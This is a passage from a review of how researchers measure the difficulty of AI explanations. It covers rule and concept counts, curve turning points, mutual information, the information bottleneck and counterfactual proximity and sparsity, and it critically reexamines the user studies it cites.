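| One more term in each conclusion | 1.3 / 1.7 | 1.6 / 2.4 | +0.12 / +0.12 |
| One more new concept | 8.4 / 4.6 | 5.9 / 6.0 | +0.25 / +0.18 |
| Spelling concepts out instead of naming them | −15.3 / −11.8 | −7.9 / −13.0 | −0.12 / −0.23 |
| One more repetition of a condition | 2.4 / 2.1 | 0.9 / 1.9 | +0.07 / +0.06 |

A new concept added more time than a new rule in every comparison. In the 2019 study, going from one concept to five added about 24 seconds, while going from two rules to ten added eight or nine. Repetition added at most a few seconds, and its effect was not statistically significant. Designers of decision sets had tried to stop rules from overlapping, which amounts to reducing repetition. Lage and colleagues conclude that designers might do better to worry about length and new concepts.

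The ranking is less certain than the later study alone suggests. In the 2018 study, eight extra rules added about 30 seconds for recipes and 26 for medicines, while four extra concepts added about 34 and 18, so the full range of sizes had roughly as large an effect as the full range of concepts. Narayanan and colleagues described the number of rules as having the biggest effect. The text of the 2019 paper reports that size had a significant effect on time only for recipes, but the p-values in its tables suggest the significant effect was for medicines instead.

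The comparison was also somewhat unfair to new concepts, because participants had to use every one of them to reach the answer but could skim past rules that did not apply. A raw count treats both kinds of parts the same, but a fairer conclusion might be that parts readers must use add more difficulty than parts they can skip.

Participants' ratings mostly followed their response times in the 2019 study, but Lage and colleagues warn that this may be partly because workers who finish faster earn more per hour. In the 2018 study, participants rated explanations from 1 to 10. Each extra rule lowered the rating by 0.17 to 0.19 points, and each repetition lowered it by 0.15 to 0.18. Participants therefore seem to have disliked repetition about as much as extra rules, even though repetition slowed them down less. An extra concept lowered ratings by 0.21 for recipes but only 0.02 for medicines.

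The changes had little effect on accuracy, and none of the effects were significant in 2019. In 2018, the only significant effects were for medicines, where accuracy fell with more rules but rose with more new concepts. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that some kinds of complexity may make people slow down and think more carefully. The researchers had told participants to put accuracy before speed, so it makes sense that the extra difficulty mainly made them take longer. The practice questions had also screened out many of the people who would have made mistakes, so we can learn little from these results about how such people would cope with a long explanation.

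The choice of task changed the difficulty but not the general pattern. Simulation was usually quickest. Verification took 4 to 16 seconds longer, and the counterfactual task took 9 to 21 seconds longer and people did it less accurately. Lage and colleagues think people doing the other two tasks first simulated the answer and then compared it with what was on the screen.

Names for new concepts slowed people down, although the researchers had expected them to help, as the theory of cognitive chunks would suggest. This may be because participants had to look up a name's definition on a separate line, while they could handle a spelled-out condition in one place. They also had little chance to learn a name before moving on to the next alien, which had a new set of rules. Designers should probably assume that a name makes an explanation easier only for readers who already know it.

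### Curves and heatmaps

Many explanations are graphs. A generalised additive model (GAM) adds up a separate contribution from each input, as the loan model does, but each contribution can follow a curve instead of a straight line. An extra $1,000 of income might add a lot to the score of someone who earns less than $50,000 and almost nothing to the score of someone who earns more. The usual explanation of a GAM is a page of graphs, one for each input.

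Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues, in *COGAM*, proposed measuring the load of such a page in visual chunks. They based this on earlier research, which found that people take longer to understand a line graph when its trend reverses more often. A curve that rises, falls and rises again has two turning points and therefore three chunks. Some inputs have a straight-line effect, and the page can show these either as straight-line graphs or as "lollipops", which are thin bars ending in a dot. The total load is then:

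load ∝ chunks in curves + α · (straight-line graphs) + β · (lollipops)

To estimate α and β, the researchers timed people as they studied and memorised one of 27 explanations of a model of house prices. Only 305 of the 1,318 people who attempted the survey passed the screening. In the fitted equation for the logarithm of reading time, each chunk in a curve contributed 0.039, each straight-line graph 0.071 and each lollipop 0.048, which makes α about 1.8. The paper gives β as 0.686, but that appears to be the ratio of a lollipop to a straight-line graph. The formula needs the ratio of a lollipop to a chunk, which is about 1.2, so a lollipop should count for somewhat more than a chunk, not less.

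The calibration gives only weak support for turning points as a unit of effort. The full equation, which also included the number of curves, accounted for 34 percent of the variation in log reading time. For a given number of curves, additional chunks slightly reduced the predicted time. Abdul and colleagues take their results to mean that people process several chunks in a batch. The two effects may also have been impossible to separate in the data, because the number of chunks rose almost in step with the number of curves.

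The main study compared three explanations of house prices: one with only lollipops, one with only curves, and a mixture chosen for high accuracy and low predicted load. Of 1,858 people who attempted the survey, 398 passed a graph-reading test. As the researchers had predicted, they read the mixture about as quickly as the lollipops and more quickly than the curves. They also reproduced the mixture and the lollipops from memory more accurately than the curves. Ratings of mental effort averaged 5.77 out of 7 and did not differ significantly, perhaps because people found all three explanations demanding. Both studies timed people who expected a memory test, and readers who can keep the graphs in view might find other things difficult.

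Kruschel, Bohlen and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots*, found a much closer fit between turning points and ratings of effort. They showed 144 curves, without labels or context, to 57 people who had passed a graph-reading test. At least 12 people rated each curve on the nine-point Paas scale, and the researchers compared the average ratings with five properties of the curves, including length and the number of kinks, meaning peaks and troughs. The number of kinks did best, accounting for 73.2 percent of the variation in average ratings, or 86.4 percent after a logarithmic transformation. The resulting formula is:

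predicted load = 1.724 + 1.377 × ln(1 + number of kinks)

The paper applies this to three graphs of the same input, produced by different kinds of GAM. The graphs with 4 and 6 kinks have nearly the same predicted load (3.9 and 4.4), while the one with 50 kinks has a predicted load of 7.1. Because of the logarithm, each additional kink adds less to the prediction. Going from one kink to two adds 0.56, while going from 11 to 12 adds 0.11. It is plausible that people stop following each turn of a very jagged line and see it as one jagged line.

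The formula also did well on judgements that the researchers had not used to fit it. When people chose the more demanding of two curves, the number of kinks agreed with their choice 75 percent of the time and disagreed 16 percent, with ties in the rest. Other people's average ratings agreed with the choice 80 percent of the time and disagreed 18 percent, so there was little room for improvement.

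The 86.4 percent is not comparable with the 34 percent from Abdul and colleagues. Kruschel and colleagues predicted averages, which smooth out differences between people, and chose curves that covered a wide range of each property, which makes a strong relationship easier to find. They also measured perceived effort rather than time. Kinks are nearly the same measure as visual chunks, although Kruschel and colleagues present them as an improvement. A smooth curve with five kinks has six chunks, and chunks accounted for 85.7 percent after the logarithmic transformation. The studies are evidence that turning points predict how demanding a single curve looks, but neither establishes how effort adds up over a page of curves with real labels.

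Heatmaps are harder to divide into parts, because a photograph may have a hundred thousand pixels and nobody reads them one at a time. Entropy can measure how concentrated a heatmap is. In an example with a handwritten digit, Bhatt and colleagues combined heatmaps into one with an entropy of 3.21, compared with 3.69 for the simplest of the originals. This is like going from about 40 equally important pixels to about 25. But entropy doesn't depend on where the pixels are. Twenty-five pixels that form one stroke of the digit have the same entropy as 25 scattered dots, although the stroke is surely easier to interpret.

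Faithfulness metrics were a poor guide to which heatmap methods would help people predict a classifier's outputs in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2022). The study tested the methods with 1,150 people in three settings, and how much the heatmaps helped varied widely between settings.

### Larger explanations that people used better

The main study by Abdul and colleagues also included questions of the form "If this factor changes from one value to another, how much does the price change?" Participants could look at the explanation again while they answered. On these questions, the ranking reversed. People were most accurate with the full set of curves, which had taken longest to read, less accurate with the mixture, and least accurate with the lollipops.

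Participants' comments suggest why. They could find the two values on a curve and read off the difference, but with lollipops they had to multiply the change by a weight, and negative weights confused some of them. The lollipops had fewer parts because they left more work to the reader. A lollipop also cannot show that an effect levels off or changes direction, so a participant who did the arithmetic correctly could still be wrong about the price.

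Lage and colleagues cite a similar finding by Allahyari and Lavesson, that people sometimes understand larger models better. They also cite an experiment by Kulesza and colleagues in which more complete explanations helped people form accurate ideas of how a recommendation system worked.

This can happen with the loan model. The two-condition rule is the smaller explanation, but the rejected applicant cannot tell from it whether a credit score of 680 would be enough. The full point system takes longer to read, but with it the applicant only has to add 12 points to 28. Counting parts estimates the effort of reading an explanation, but the effort of using it also depends on how much the reader must work out, which can increase when parts are removed. Size is therefore a safer proxy when the explanations being compared contain the information needed to answer the same questions.

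### The same logic in different forms

Two explanations can also contain the same information and still differ in difficulty. The clearest measurements come from the Harvard experiments, where replacing a named concept with its definition saved participants 8 to 15 seconds without changing the logic. In pilot studies, Lage and colleagues found that people followed a list of rules more easily than the same rules in paragraphs, and that the choice between "if A, then B" and "B if A" affected both speed and accuracy.

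The best form may also depend on the subject. Lage and colleagues cite one study in which people were more accurate at credit scoring with decision tables than with other forms, and another in which people preferred trees to tables for games. A proxy computed only from the underlying logic would give equivalent forms the same score, so it could not help a designer choose between them.

Sabbatini, in *A Parametric Model of Cognitive Complexity for Symbolic Knowledge-Based Decision Systems*, a 2026 paper, tries to account for such differences with a single formula. It combines the number of rules, the depth and logical form of each rule, the order of reading, and the reader's tolerance for each of these:

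cost of a rule = (structural cost)^γ₁ × (branching)^γ₂

total effort = (number of rules)^γ₃ × (average cost of a rule) × (order factor)^γ₄

A comparison such as "income is below $45,000" has a structural cost of 2, one for the variable and one for the number. Joining conditions with "and" adds their costs, which is how depth enters the formula. Joining them with "or" averages their costs but increases the branching, the number of alternatives to consider. The order factor is 1 if people can read the rules in any order. If each rule applies only when the earlier ones have failed, the factor is (s + 1) ÷ 2 for s rules. Each γ is above 1 if the reader finds that kind of complexity especially hard, and below 1 if the reader tolerates it.

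The loan rule can be written as two equivalent lists. The short list is "If income is below $45,000 and debt is above $15,000, reject; otherwise approve." The long list is "If income is $45,000 or more, approve; otherwise, if debt is $15,000 or less, approve; otherwise reject." A final "otherwise" rule costs nothing. With every γ at 1, the scores are:

short list: 2 rules × average cost 2 × order factor 1.5 = 6

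long list: 3 rules × average cost 1.33 × order factor 2 = 8

Sabbatini also describes a profile for a non-expert who dislikes complicated rules but does not mind reading many simple ones. It sets γ₁ and γ₂ to 1.3, and γ₃ and γ₄ to 0.7. For this reader the short list scores 6.5 and the long list 5.8, so the long list becomes easier. Changing the profile can affect scores much more than this. Sabbatini scored several equivalent sets of rules for identifying species of iris. One set, taken from a decision tree, scored 13 for the non-expert and 44 for a domain expert who dislikes long, sequential lists.

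Nobody has shown that these scores match human effort. Sabbatini calculated them without having people read the rules, made up the reader profiles as illustrations, and left user studies for future work. The paper calls the calculations a validation, but they show only that the formula gives different scores to different forms and readers, which follows from how Sabbatini built it. If a researcher could choose the values of γ after seeing how long people took, the formula would fit many possible results, so a fair test would have to estimate each reader's tolerance on one set of rules and predict their effort on another.

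In the meantime, the Harvard experiments allow a rough comparison with the formula. In their pilot studies, Lage and colleagues found no significant difference between the effects of "and" and "or". This agrees with the formula when every γ is 1, since it then gives two simple comparisons a score of 4 whether "and" or "or" joins them. But the formula has no term for newly defined concepts, even though each one slowed participants more than an extra rule did.

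## How much of the input an explanation keeps

Counting the parts of an explanation ignores how precise each part is. "Income is below $45,000" and "income is $40,000" are each one condition, but the second gives much more detail about the applicant. Some researchers therefore measure an explanation's distance from the input by how much detail it discards. (This differs from the distance between an input and a counterfactual, which compares two inputs.) The reader has to process whatever detail remains, so an explanation that keeps less should be easier to understand.

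### Measuring detail in bits

Mutual information, written I(X;Z), is the average amount by which seeing the explanation Z reduces uncertainty about the input X. The unit is the bit, and each bit halves the number of equally likely possibilities. In symbols:

I(X;Z) = H(X) − H(X|Z)

H(X) is the uncertainty about the input before anyone sees the explanation, and H(X|Z) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The entropy of attributions describes how one explanation spreads its scores, but mutual information is an average over all the inputs a model might receive, so it can be used to compare two ways of explaining but not to score a single rejection letter.

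Suppose a robot is equally likely to be in any cell of a 5×5 grid, and an explanation names only the region containing it. Before the explanation, the uncertainty about the robot's position is log₂ 25 ≈ 4.64 bits. If the whole grid is one region, the explanation rules nothing out and carries 0 bits. If the regions are five equal strips, five cells remain possible, which leaves log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits of uncertainty, so the explanation carries 4.64 − 2.32 = 2.32 bits. If every cell is its own region, the explanation carries all 4.64 bits.

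The amount of information an explanation keeps depends on the sizes of the regions as well as their number. Splitting the grid into regions of 12 and 13 cells gives almost exactly 1 bit, but splitting it into regions of 1 and 24 cells gives only 0.24 bits, because the input is nearly always in the large region.

The loan rule sorts applicants into two groups, so learning an applicant's group gives at most one bit of information. The feature attributions keep far more, because anyone who knew the average applicant's values could work backwards from the four attributions to this applicant's income, debt, credit score and years employed.

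In 2020, Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez proposed measuring simplicity by the mutual information I(X;Z), the information that an explanation Z keeps about the input X. They argued that a lower value means a simpler explanation, and also a broader one, because many inputs share it. They paired it with I(Z;Y), the information that Z keeps about the output Y, as a measure of faithfulness. They applied both measures to the features in which a method expresses its explanations, such as exact or rounded measurements, rather than to the explanations themselves. Few others seem to have adopted I(X;Z) as an evaluation metric. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a review of 362 publications, lists their paper as the only source for it.

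The researchers' own example shows that it matters which details an explanation loses. A decision tree used ten measurements of handwriting to identify which of 12 copyists had written part of a medieval Bible. The researchers explained one of its decisions with LIME, a method that ranks features by their influence. The original measurements had a mutual information of 8.80 with the input. Overwriting three randomly chosen measurements with a meaningless value reduced this to 3.70, and sorting every measurement into a few ranges reduced it to 0.92. But the explanation based on ranges agreed better with the tree's rules than the one based on overwritten measurements, which had lost a measurement the decision depended on.

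### Keeping the details that matter

The information bottleneck, which Tishby, Pereira and Bialek introduced in 1999, is a method for choosing which details to keep. It looks for the Z that makes this quantity as large as possible:

I(Y;Z) − β · I(X;Z)

The first term favours information about the output, and the second penalises each bit of detail about the input by a weight β, which the designer sets. Suppose each cell of the grid has a reward that depends only on its row: 1, 0.5, 0, −0.5 and −1 from top to bottom. The table compares six ways of grouping the cells. Its last column gives the distortion, the average squared error of a reader who guesses that each cell's reward is the average for its group.

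| Grouping | Bits about the cell | Bits about the reward | Score at β = 0.5 | Distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One group | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Top two rows; bottom three rows | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.49 | 0.125 |
| Top and bottom rows; middle three rows | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.49 | 0.5 |
| Five rows | 2.32 | 2.32 | 1.16 | 0 |
| Five columns | 2.32 | 0 | −1.16 | 0.5 |
| All 25 cells | 4.64 | 2.32 | 0 | 0 |

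When β is 0, there is no penalty for detail, so the five rows tie with the 25 separate cells. When β is between 0 and 1, the five rows are best because they keep everything about the reward and nothing else. When β is above 1, the penalty for each bit is larger than the most it can add to the score, so the single group is best. Some papers multiply the other term by β instead, so raising β has the opposite effect. One of these, *Learnability for the Information Bottleneck*, warns that with a badly chosen β the best solution keeps no information about the input.

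In this example, gradually raising β makes the answer jump from five rows to one group, with no explanation of intermediate detail in between. *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios* (Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk, 2018) proves that this happens whenever the input completely determines the output. This is a serious restriction for explaining AI models, because many of them always give the same output for the same input. A designer who wants intermediate detail can instead set a limit on I(X;Z) and maximise I(Y;Z) within it, or use an alternative objective that the paper proposes.

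Even then, the best solution by this measure may be a poor explanation. Suppose the designer tosses a coin for each cell, names the correct row on heads and says nothing on tails. This keeps 1.16 bits about the cell and 1.16 about the reward, and no explanation that keeps 1.16 bits about the cell can keep more about the reward. The two groupings with 0.97 bits also keep equal amounts of information about the reward, but one of them puts the best row with the worst, so a reader would guess 0 for both rows. Distortion takes the size of such errors into account.

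### Does workload rise with the number of bits?

Sanneman and colleagues tested whether people's workload varies with I(X;Z), which they call complexity, and whether people's understanding varies with distortion. The explanations described reward functions, which specify how desirable each situation is for an AI agent.

Their first experiment used two 5×5 grids with rewards between −1 and 1. On the regular grid, one square had a reward of 1, and the reward fell by 0.33 with each step away from it. On the random grid, each square had a random reward. The second experiment used 122 colours. Under one reward function, a colour's reward was the amount of blue in it. Under the other, the researchers divided the range of blue into eight bands and gave the bands jumbled rewards, so two almost identical colours could have very different rewards. Each explanation was a heatmap that divided the squares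 or colours into one to eight regions and showed a single reward for each.

To vary complexity and distortion separately, the researchers used the information bottleneck to make some maps that predicted the reward well and others that predicted something irrelevant. The second kind predicted a square's column in the grids, which produced vertical strips, and the amount of red in the colours. These maps could be as complex as those that predicted the reward well but had higher distortion, like the five columns in the table above. Each experiment had 15 possible maps for each reward function, from three objectives at five levels of complexity.

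The researchers recruited participants online. Fifty-one people completed the grid experiment and 47 completed the colour experiment, and the analysis included 45 from each. Each person saw one map for each of the two reward functions. After each map, they took two tests of understanding and answered the six NASA-TLX questions about workload.

In the first test, feature ranking, people ranked squares or colours by importance, which meant the size of the reward, whether positive or negative. The researchers broke each ranking into pairwise comparisons, such as "A matters more than B", and calculated:

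feature ranking = (comparisons in both the person's ranking and the true one) ÷ (comparisons in either)

In the second test, best demonstration, people chose a path across a grid to collect as much reward as possible. In the colour experiment, the path ran through coloured samples. The score depends on how much reward the person's path lost compared with the best one:

best demonstration = 1 − (best total − person's total) ÷ (best total − worst total)

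If the best path collects 4 points, the worst −4 and the person's 2, the score is 1 − 2/8 = 0.75.

The table gives the rank correlations for each reward function.

| | Random grid | Regular grid | Colours, smooth reward | Colours, jumbled reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workload and complexity | 0.53 (p < 0.001) | 0.23 (p = 0.13) | 0.24 (p = 0.06) | 0.18 (p = 0.11) |
| Feature ranking and distortion | −0.83 (p < 0.001) | −0.97 (p < 0.001) | −0.47 (p < 0.001) | −0.40 (p < 0.001) |
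| Best demonstration and distortion | −0.68 (p < 0.001) | −0.63 (p < 0.001) | weak, not significant | weak, not significant |

Workload rose with complexity in all four cases, but the increase was significant only for the random grid. The two colour results are probably weaker than they look, because their reported p-values seem to come from one-sided tests. With 45 people, two-sided tests of correlations of 0.24 and 0.18 would give p-values of about 0.11 and 0.24.

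Pooling the two reward functions in each experiment gives better evidence. In a model that allowed for some people giving higher ratings than others, workload rose significantly with complexity in both experiments. Each extra bit added 33.5 points to the workload score for the grids and 39.4 for the colours. The scores appear to be sums of six ratings out of 100, in which case each extra bit raised the average rating by about six points.

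In the colour experiment, scores on the path test did not depend significantly on distortion, even in the combined analysis (p = 0.12). Sanneman and her co-authors suggest two reasons. Some people found the best path by guessing, even with a map that contained almost no information. The map was also separate from the grid on which people chose their path, so they had to translate between the two. In the grid experiment, the map lay on the task grid.

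The strong results for feature ranking, including a correlation of −0.97, mainly show that people could read the maps. Participants knew only what the map showed about the rewards, so the map's accuracy limited the score of anyone who copied it carefully. In the combined analysis of the grids, the fitted line gives a score of only 0.35 out of 1 for a map with no distortion, so either people still made many mistakes or the scoring was strict.

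The workload result would be more useful if the study had compared bits with a plain count of regions, which might have predicted workload equally well. When regions are the same size, the number of bits is the logarithm of the number of regions, and a rank correlation is the same whichever of the two is used. People also rated their workload after ranking the squares and choosing a path, so some of the load may have come from those tests.

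If the relationship holds elsewhere, a designer could set an acceptable workload, find the corresponding number of bits, and choose the explanation with the least distortion at that number of bits. The researchers acknowledge that their method requires the true reward function and slows down on larger problems.

### What the number of bits leaves out

Mutual information doesn't depend on how an explanation is presented. *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (Foresti, Franzese and colleagues, 2026) gives the theorem that mutual information stays the same when each value of a variable is given its own new label. A lender could therefore encrypt its explanations without changing I(X;Z). A division into five neat strips and a division into five sets of scattered cells both carry 2.32 bits, but most people would surely find the strips easier to remember.

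Complexity also ignores what the reader knows or can work out. The regular grid has seven different rewards, so an exact map needs seven regions, but a reader who notices the pattern needs to remember only the best square and the size of the drop per step. This may be why complexity predicted workload less well on the regular grid. That explanation is speculative, because two-thirds of the possible maps divided both grids into the same strips, and with 45 people the difference between 0.53 and 0.23 could easily be due to chance.

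The number of bits an explanation keeps also doesn't reflect redundant text. Saribatur, Langer and Schmid (2026), in *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations*, had 99 people learn rules for classifying flowers, mushrooms and cacti. For each kind, participants read two examples with explanations and then classified six new specimens without explanations. Some explanations clustered details, for instance by replacing "water" and "mud" with "water or mud". Others removed details that all the specimens shared, such as spiky leaves. Clustering reduces the number of bits, but removing a detail that never varies does not, because such a detail carries no information about the specimen.

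People who read clustered explanations classified more accurately than people who read the full ones, but not significantly faster. The group whose explanations had both clustering and removal was faster than either of these groups. Saribatur and her co-authors attribute the gain in speed to removal. That is plausible, but removal on its own had no significant effect on speed in a group of only 15 people. The explanations were also no longer on the screen when people were timed, so the times measured how quickly they applied what they had learned. If the researchers are right about removal, I(X;Z) cannot detect the change that saved time.

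The explanation with the fewest bits does not always produce the least work. A blank page has a mutual information of 0, but explanations lowered people's ratings of mental demand in *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do*. More detail may still be a burden past some point. In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), a study of breast cancer care, more complex and detailed explanations increased mental demand. I(X;Z) measures only the detail in the explanation, but people's ratings also include the work of doing the task without enough help.

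### Estimating bits for images and text

The grid calculations are exact because there are only 25 inputs and their probabilities are known. Nobody can list every possible photograph or loan letter with its probability, so researchers have to estimate mutual information from samples. Abdelaleem (2025), in *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data*, calls this "notoriously difficult" and finds that estimators based on neural networks can be reliable when a few underlying factors account for the relationship between the variables. Foresti and colleagues compared several types of estimator on artificial data and on images, and none was best in every case. The number of samples needed can grow exponentially with the mutual information, as they also point out, so the explanations that keep the most detail are the hardest to measure.

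The handwriting example shows this problem on a small scale. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez estimated that the original measurements had 0.49 units of information about the tree's output, and that the version with three measurements overwritten had 0.51. Overwriting measurements at random cannot add information about the output, so at least one estimate must be slightly wrong, even though both are averages over 50 runs.

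Continuous inputs cause a further difficulty. Kolchinsky and colleagues note that I(X;Z) can be unbounded when Z is an exact function of such an input. In practice, the measured value then depends on how finely Z is rounded. An attribution of −10.37 keeps more bits than one of −10, though a reader would hardly notice the difference.

### A load formula for speech and text

Rajhans and Khawarey (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Comparing Voice and Text Explainability*, propose a formula that counts length as well as information:

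L = α · D + β · H

L is the cognitive load, D is the explanation's duration in seconds of audio or number of words, and H is the entropy of the message, a rough measure of its complexity. The constants α and β weight D and H, and this β is unrelated to the β in the information bottleneck. If α is 0.1 and β is 1, a 30-word explanation with an entropy of 2 has a load of 5. Padding it to 60 words without changing the entropy raises the load to 8. The formula can therefore penalise redundant text, which I(X;Z) cannot.

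Rajhans and Khawarey then define comprehension efficiency as the share of an explanation's information that a user retains, divided by L. They report that text is more efficient than speech, but they tested the formula on 360 simulated samples, not on people. The simulation used artificial feature attributions and assumed values for users' cognitive capacity, so the advantage of text follows from the assumptions. They varied the weight given to trust to see whether the overall rankings changed, but did not report doing the same for α and β. They leave estimating those constants from real users to future work.

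## How far a counterfactual lies from the original input

A counterfactual explanation presents a changed version of the input, so distance can also mean how far that version is from the original. If the changed loan application differs from the real one only in its income, the applicant has just one pair of numbers to compare, so a counterfactual close to the original should be easier to follow. Under mutual information, an explanation counts as easier when it keeps less of the input, but a close counterfactual keeps nearly all of it. The two ideas are still compatible, because applicants already know their own details and can ignore whatever stays the same.

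### The nearest input with a different output

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed a method for finding such counterfactuals that many later methods extend. They wanted to help people understand, contest or change a decision without having to learn how the model works. Borrowing the philosophers' idea of a "closest possible world", they look for the changed input x′ that solves:

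min over x′, max over λ:  λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here f(x′) is the model's output for the changed input, y′ is the output the person wants, and d(x, x′) is the distance from the original input x. The weight λ sets the penalty for missing the target. In practice, the search solves for x′ repeatedly and raises λ until the output is close enough to y′. Suppose the loan applicant needs 40 points and the search may change only debt, where d is the change in debt divided by its $180,000 range. When λ is 0.001, the best solution stops 2.8 points short of approval, because gaining the last few points would add more to the distance than it would remove from the penalty. Raising λ to 0.1 reduces the shortfall to 0.03 points.

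Researchers usually score the result in two ways. Proximity is the distance between the two inputs, and sparsity is the number of features that differ. On both measures, despite their names, a lower number means a smaller change. A common version of proximity divides each change by the feature's range, so that dollars and years become comparable:

proximity = Σ |xᵢ − xᵢ′| ÷ rangeᵢ

Suppose that among the lender's applicants, incomes span $120,000, debts $180,000 and credit scores 500 points. Each of these counterfactuals would bring the rejected applicant to exactly 40 points:

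| Change to the application | Features changed | Share of each range | Total distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income up $12,000 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Income up $3,600, credit score up 15, debt down $5,400 | 3 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| Debt down $12,000 | 1 | 0.067 | 0.067 |

Raising income alone is sparser than making three small changes, but the three small changes are closer to the original input. According to *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026), some methods minimise the set of features to change, while others allow more features to change if the overall shift is small.

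Cutting debt is better than the three-part change on both measures because the loan model is linear, and cutting debt by a given share of its range adds more points than changing any other input by the same share. Changing only debt therefore gives the shortest distance and leaves the other inputs alone. Wachter and her co-authors recommend adding up absolute changes (the L1 or Manhattan distance), partly because its closest solutions tend to change few features. Adding up squared changes favours spreading the change across features. If years of employment range from 0 to 40, the closest loan counterfactual by squared distance changes all four inputs: about $6,200 less debt, $2,700 more income, nine or ten more points of credit score and seven more months of work.

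The distance depends on how each feature is scaled as much as on the formula. Wachter and colleagues divide each change by the feature's median absolute deviation, which is the typical distance of people from the median. A few applicants with very large debts can stretch the range of debts, but they have little effect on the median absolute deviation. If the median absolute deviation is $5,000 for debt and $15,000 for income, cutting debt by $12,000 has a distance of 2.4 and raising income by $12,000 has a distance of 0.8. The change of scale has made raising income the closer option, although the applicant, the model and the sentence are the same.

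A poor choice of distance can produce nonsensical counterfactuals. Wachter and colleagues trained a neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores, then looked for the closest inputs that would have led to an average prediction. For one student, the closest counterfactual by unscaled squared distance included an earlier grade average of −1.6. With the distance they recommend, the earlier grades stayed the same and the exam score fell from 48 to 32.4.

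They argued that counterfactuals are much easier to communicate and understand when only a few variables change, but they did not test this on readers. The assumption is still common. Dembinsky and colleagues list 25 papers that measure proximity or sparsity, and explain that changes are kept small to make counterfactuals understandable and believable. *RecourseBench* (2026), a benchmark of methods for advising people on how to reverse a decision, favors changes to fewer features because they are "cognitively and operationally simpler". *Faithful, Sufficient and Understandable* (2026) measures how understandable a change to a graph is by the shares of edges and nodes it alters.

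The case for sparsity as a measure of difficulty is stronger than the case for proximity. A counterfactual sentence mentions only the features that change, so sparsity counts the parts someone has to read. Proximity doesn't affect the length. "With an income of $52,000, you would have been approved" takes as long to read as the same sentence with $90,000. The closer figure does tell the applicant more, because it shows exactly where the threshold lies if their other details stay the same. Researchers could easily mistake this extra information for a reduction in effort.

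### Do people learn more from close counterfactuals?

Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022), in *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer*, tested this with an online game called Alien Zoo. Players fed a pack of aliens by choosing up to six leaves from each of five plants, and the pack grew or shrank depending on the mixture. Players did not know that only three plants mattered: more of plant 2 helped, but only alongside one or two leaves of plant 4 or at least four leaves of plant 5. After every second round, the game showed players their last two choices and mixtures that would have worked better.

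One group saw the mixtures closest to the player's choice that would have done better. The other saw "plausible" mixtures, which had to appear in the model's training data and so tended to be further from what the player had chosen. The researchers expected plausible counterfactuals to teach more by giving players a better idea of the data. They recruited 100 people and analysed results from the 74 who passed quality checks.

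Instead, players who saw the closest counterfactuals had larger packs by the end of the 12 rounds, and the difference was significant in the last two. The paper's test statistics for these two rounds seem to be swapped. If so, the difference in round 12 is convincing, but the one in round 11 would probably not be significant after correcting for comparisons across 12 rounds. Pack size also carries over from round to round, so a difference at the end reflects players' earlier choices as well as what they knew by then.

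The groups did not differ significantly on the other measures: how long they took to choose, how understandable or useful they rated the feedback, and how well they could say afterwards which plants mattered. Kuhl and colleagues suggest that larger gaps between a player's choice and the counterfactual may have increased mental load, that near misses may have motivated players, or that similar mixtures may have seemed more believable. They did not measure mental load, and the decision times show no evidence of it.

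The closest counterfactuals may also have been more informative. They never change a plant that makes no difference to the model, because that would add distance. A mixture from the training data can change several such plants at once, so the player has to work out which change helped. If this was why the closest counterfactuals helped, players should have become better at identifying the irrelevant plants, but they did not. The study is therefore good evidence that proximity can help people perform a task, but weak evidence that it reduces their effort.

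In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026), Liedeker, Ell and colleagues compared seven metrics, including proximity and sparsity, with people's ratings. They generated 85 counterfactuals for models that predicted whether mushrooms were poisonous, people's obesity levels, and whether patients had heart disease. Each of 167 participants saw 12 counterfactuals as tables with the changed features highlighted, and rated each one for understandability, plausibility, detail, satisfaction and the accuracy of the prediction. The researchers averaged about 24 ratings for each counterfactual before comparing them with the metrics.

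Across all 85 counterfactuals, proximity and sparsity both had correlations of less than 0.1 in size with the combined rating. So did every other metric except one, the "trust score", at 0.307. The name is misleading, because this score does not measure whether anyone trusts the model. It is a ratio of distances:

trust score = (distance to training examples of the nearest other class) ÷ (distance to training examples of the predicted class)

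A mushroom that the model classifies as edible gets a high trust score if it is much closer to edible mushrooms in the training data than to poisonous ones.

The correlations were weak overall, but two of the datasets showed opposite patterns. For mushrooms, proximity, sparsity and two other metrics correlated negatively (between −0.38 and −0.64) with ratings of detail, satisfaction and overall quality. For obesity, the correlations were mostly positive, and for heart disease they were weak and had no consistent direction. Liedeker and colleagues conclude that people preferred fewer and smaller changes for mushrooms, and more comprehensive explanations for obesity.

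That interpretation may be backwards. Participants answered on a scale from 1, "Definitely Yes", to 4, "Definitely No", and the researchers do not mention reversing it. If they didn't, a negative correlation means that larger changes received better ratings. Understandability had the lowest average of the five ratings, 1.87. On the original scale, this means people found the counterfactuals fairly easy to understand and were less happy with their detail and plausibility. On a reversed scale, it would mean they found these short tables with highlighted changes hard to understand, which seems less likely. Either way, the direction of the relationship depended on the dataset, so a designer could not use either metric to predict ratings in a new setting.

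The understandability ratings matter more for readability than the combined score. They averaged 1.83 for mushrooms, 1.85 for obesity and 1.95 for heart disease. Ratings of individual counterfactuals also differed little, with a standard deviation of 0.22, which left little variation for any metric to explain. All the counterfactuals came from one method that already tries to keep changes small, so the study may have lacked the long, distant counterfactuals that people would find difficult. The researchers singled out some ratings as correlating with proximity or sparsity, but understandability was not one of them.

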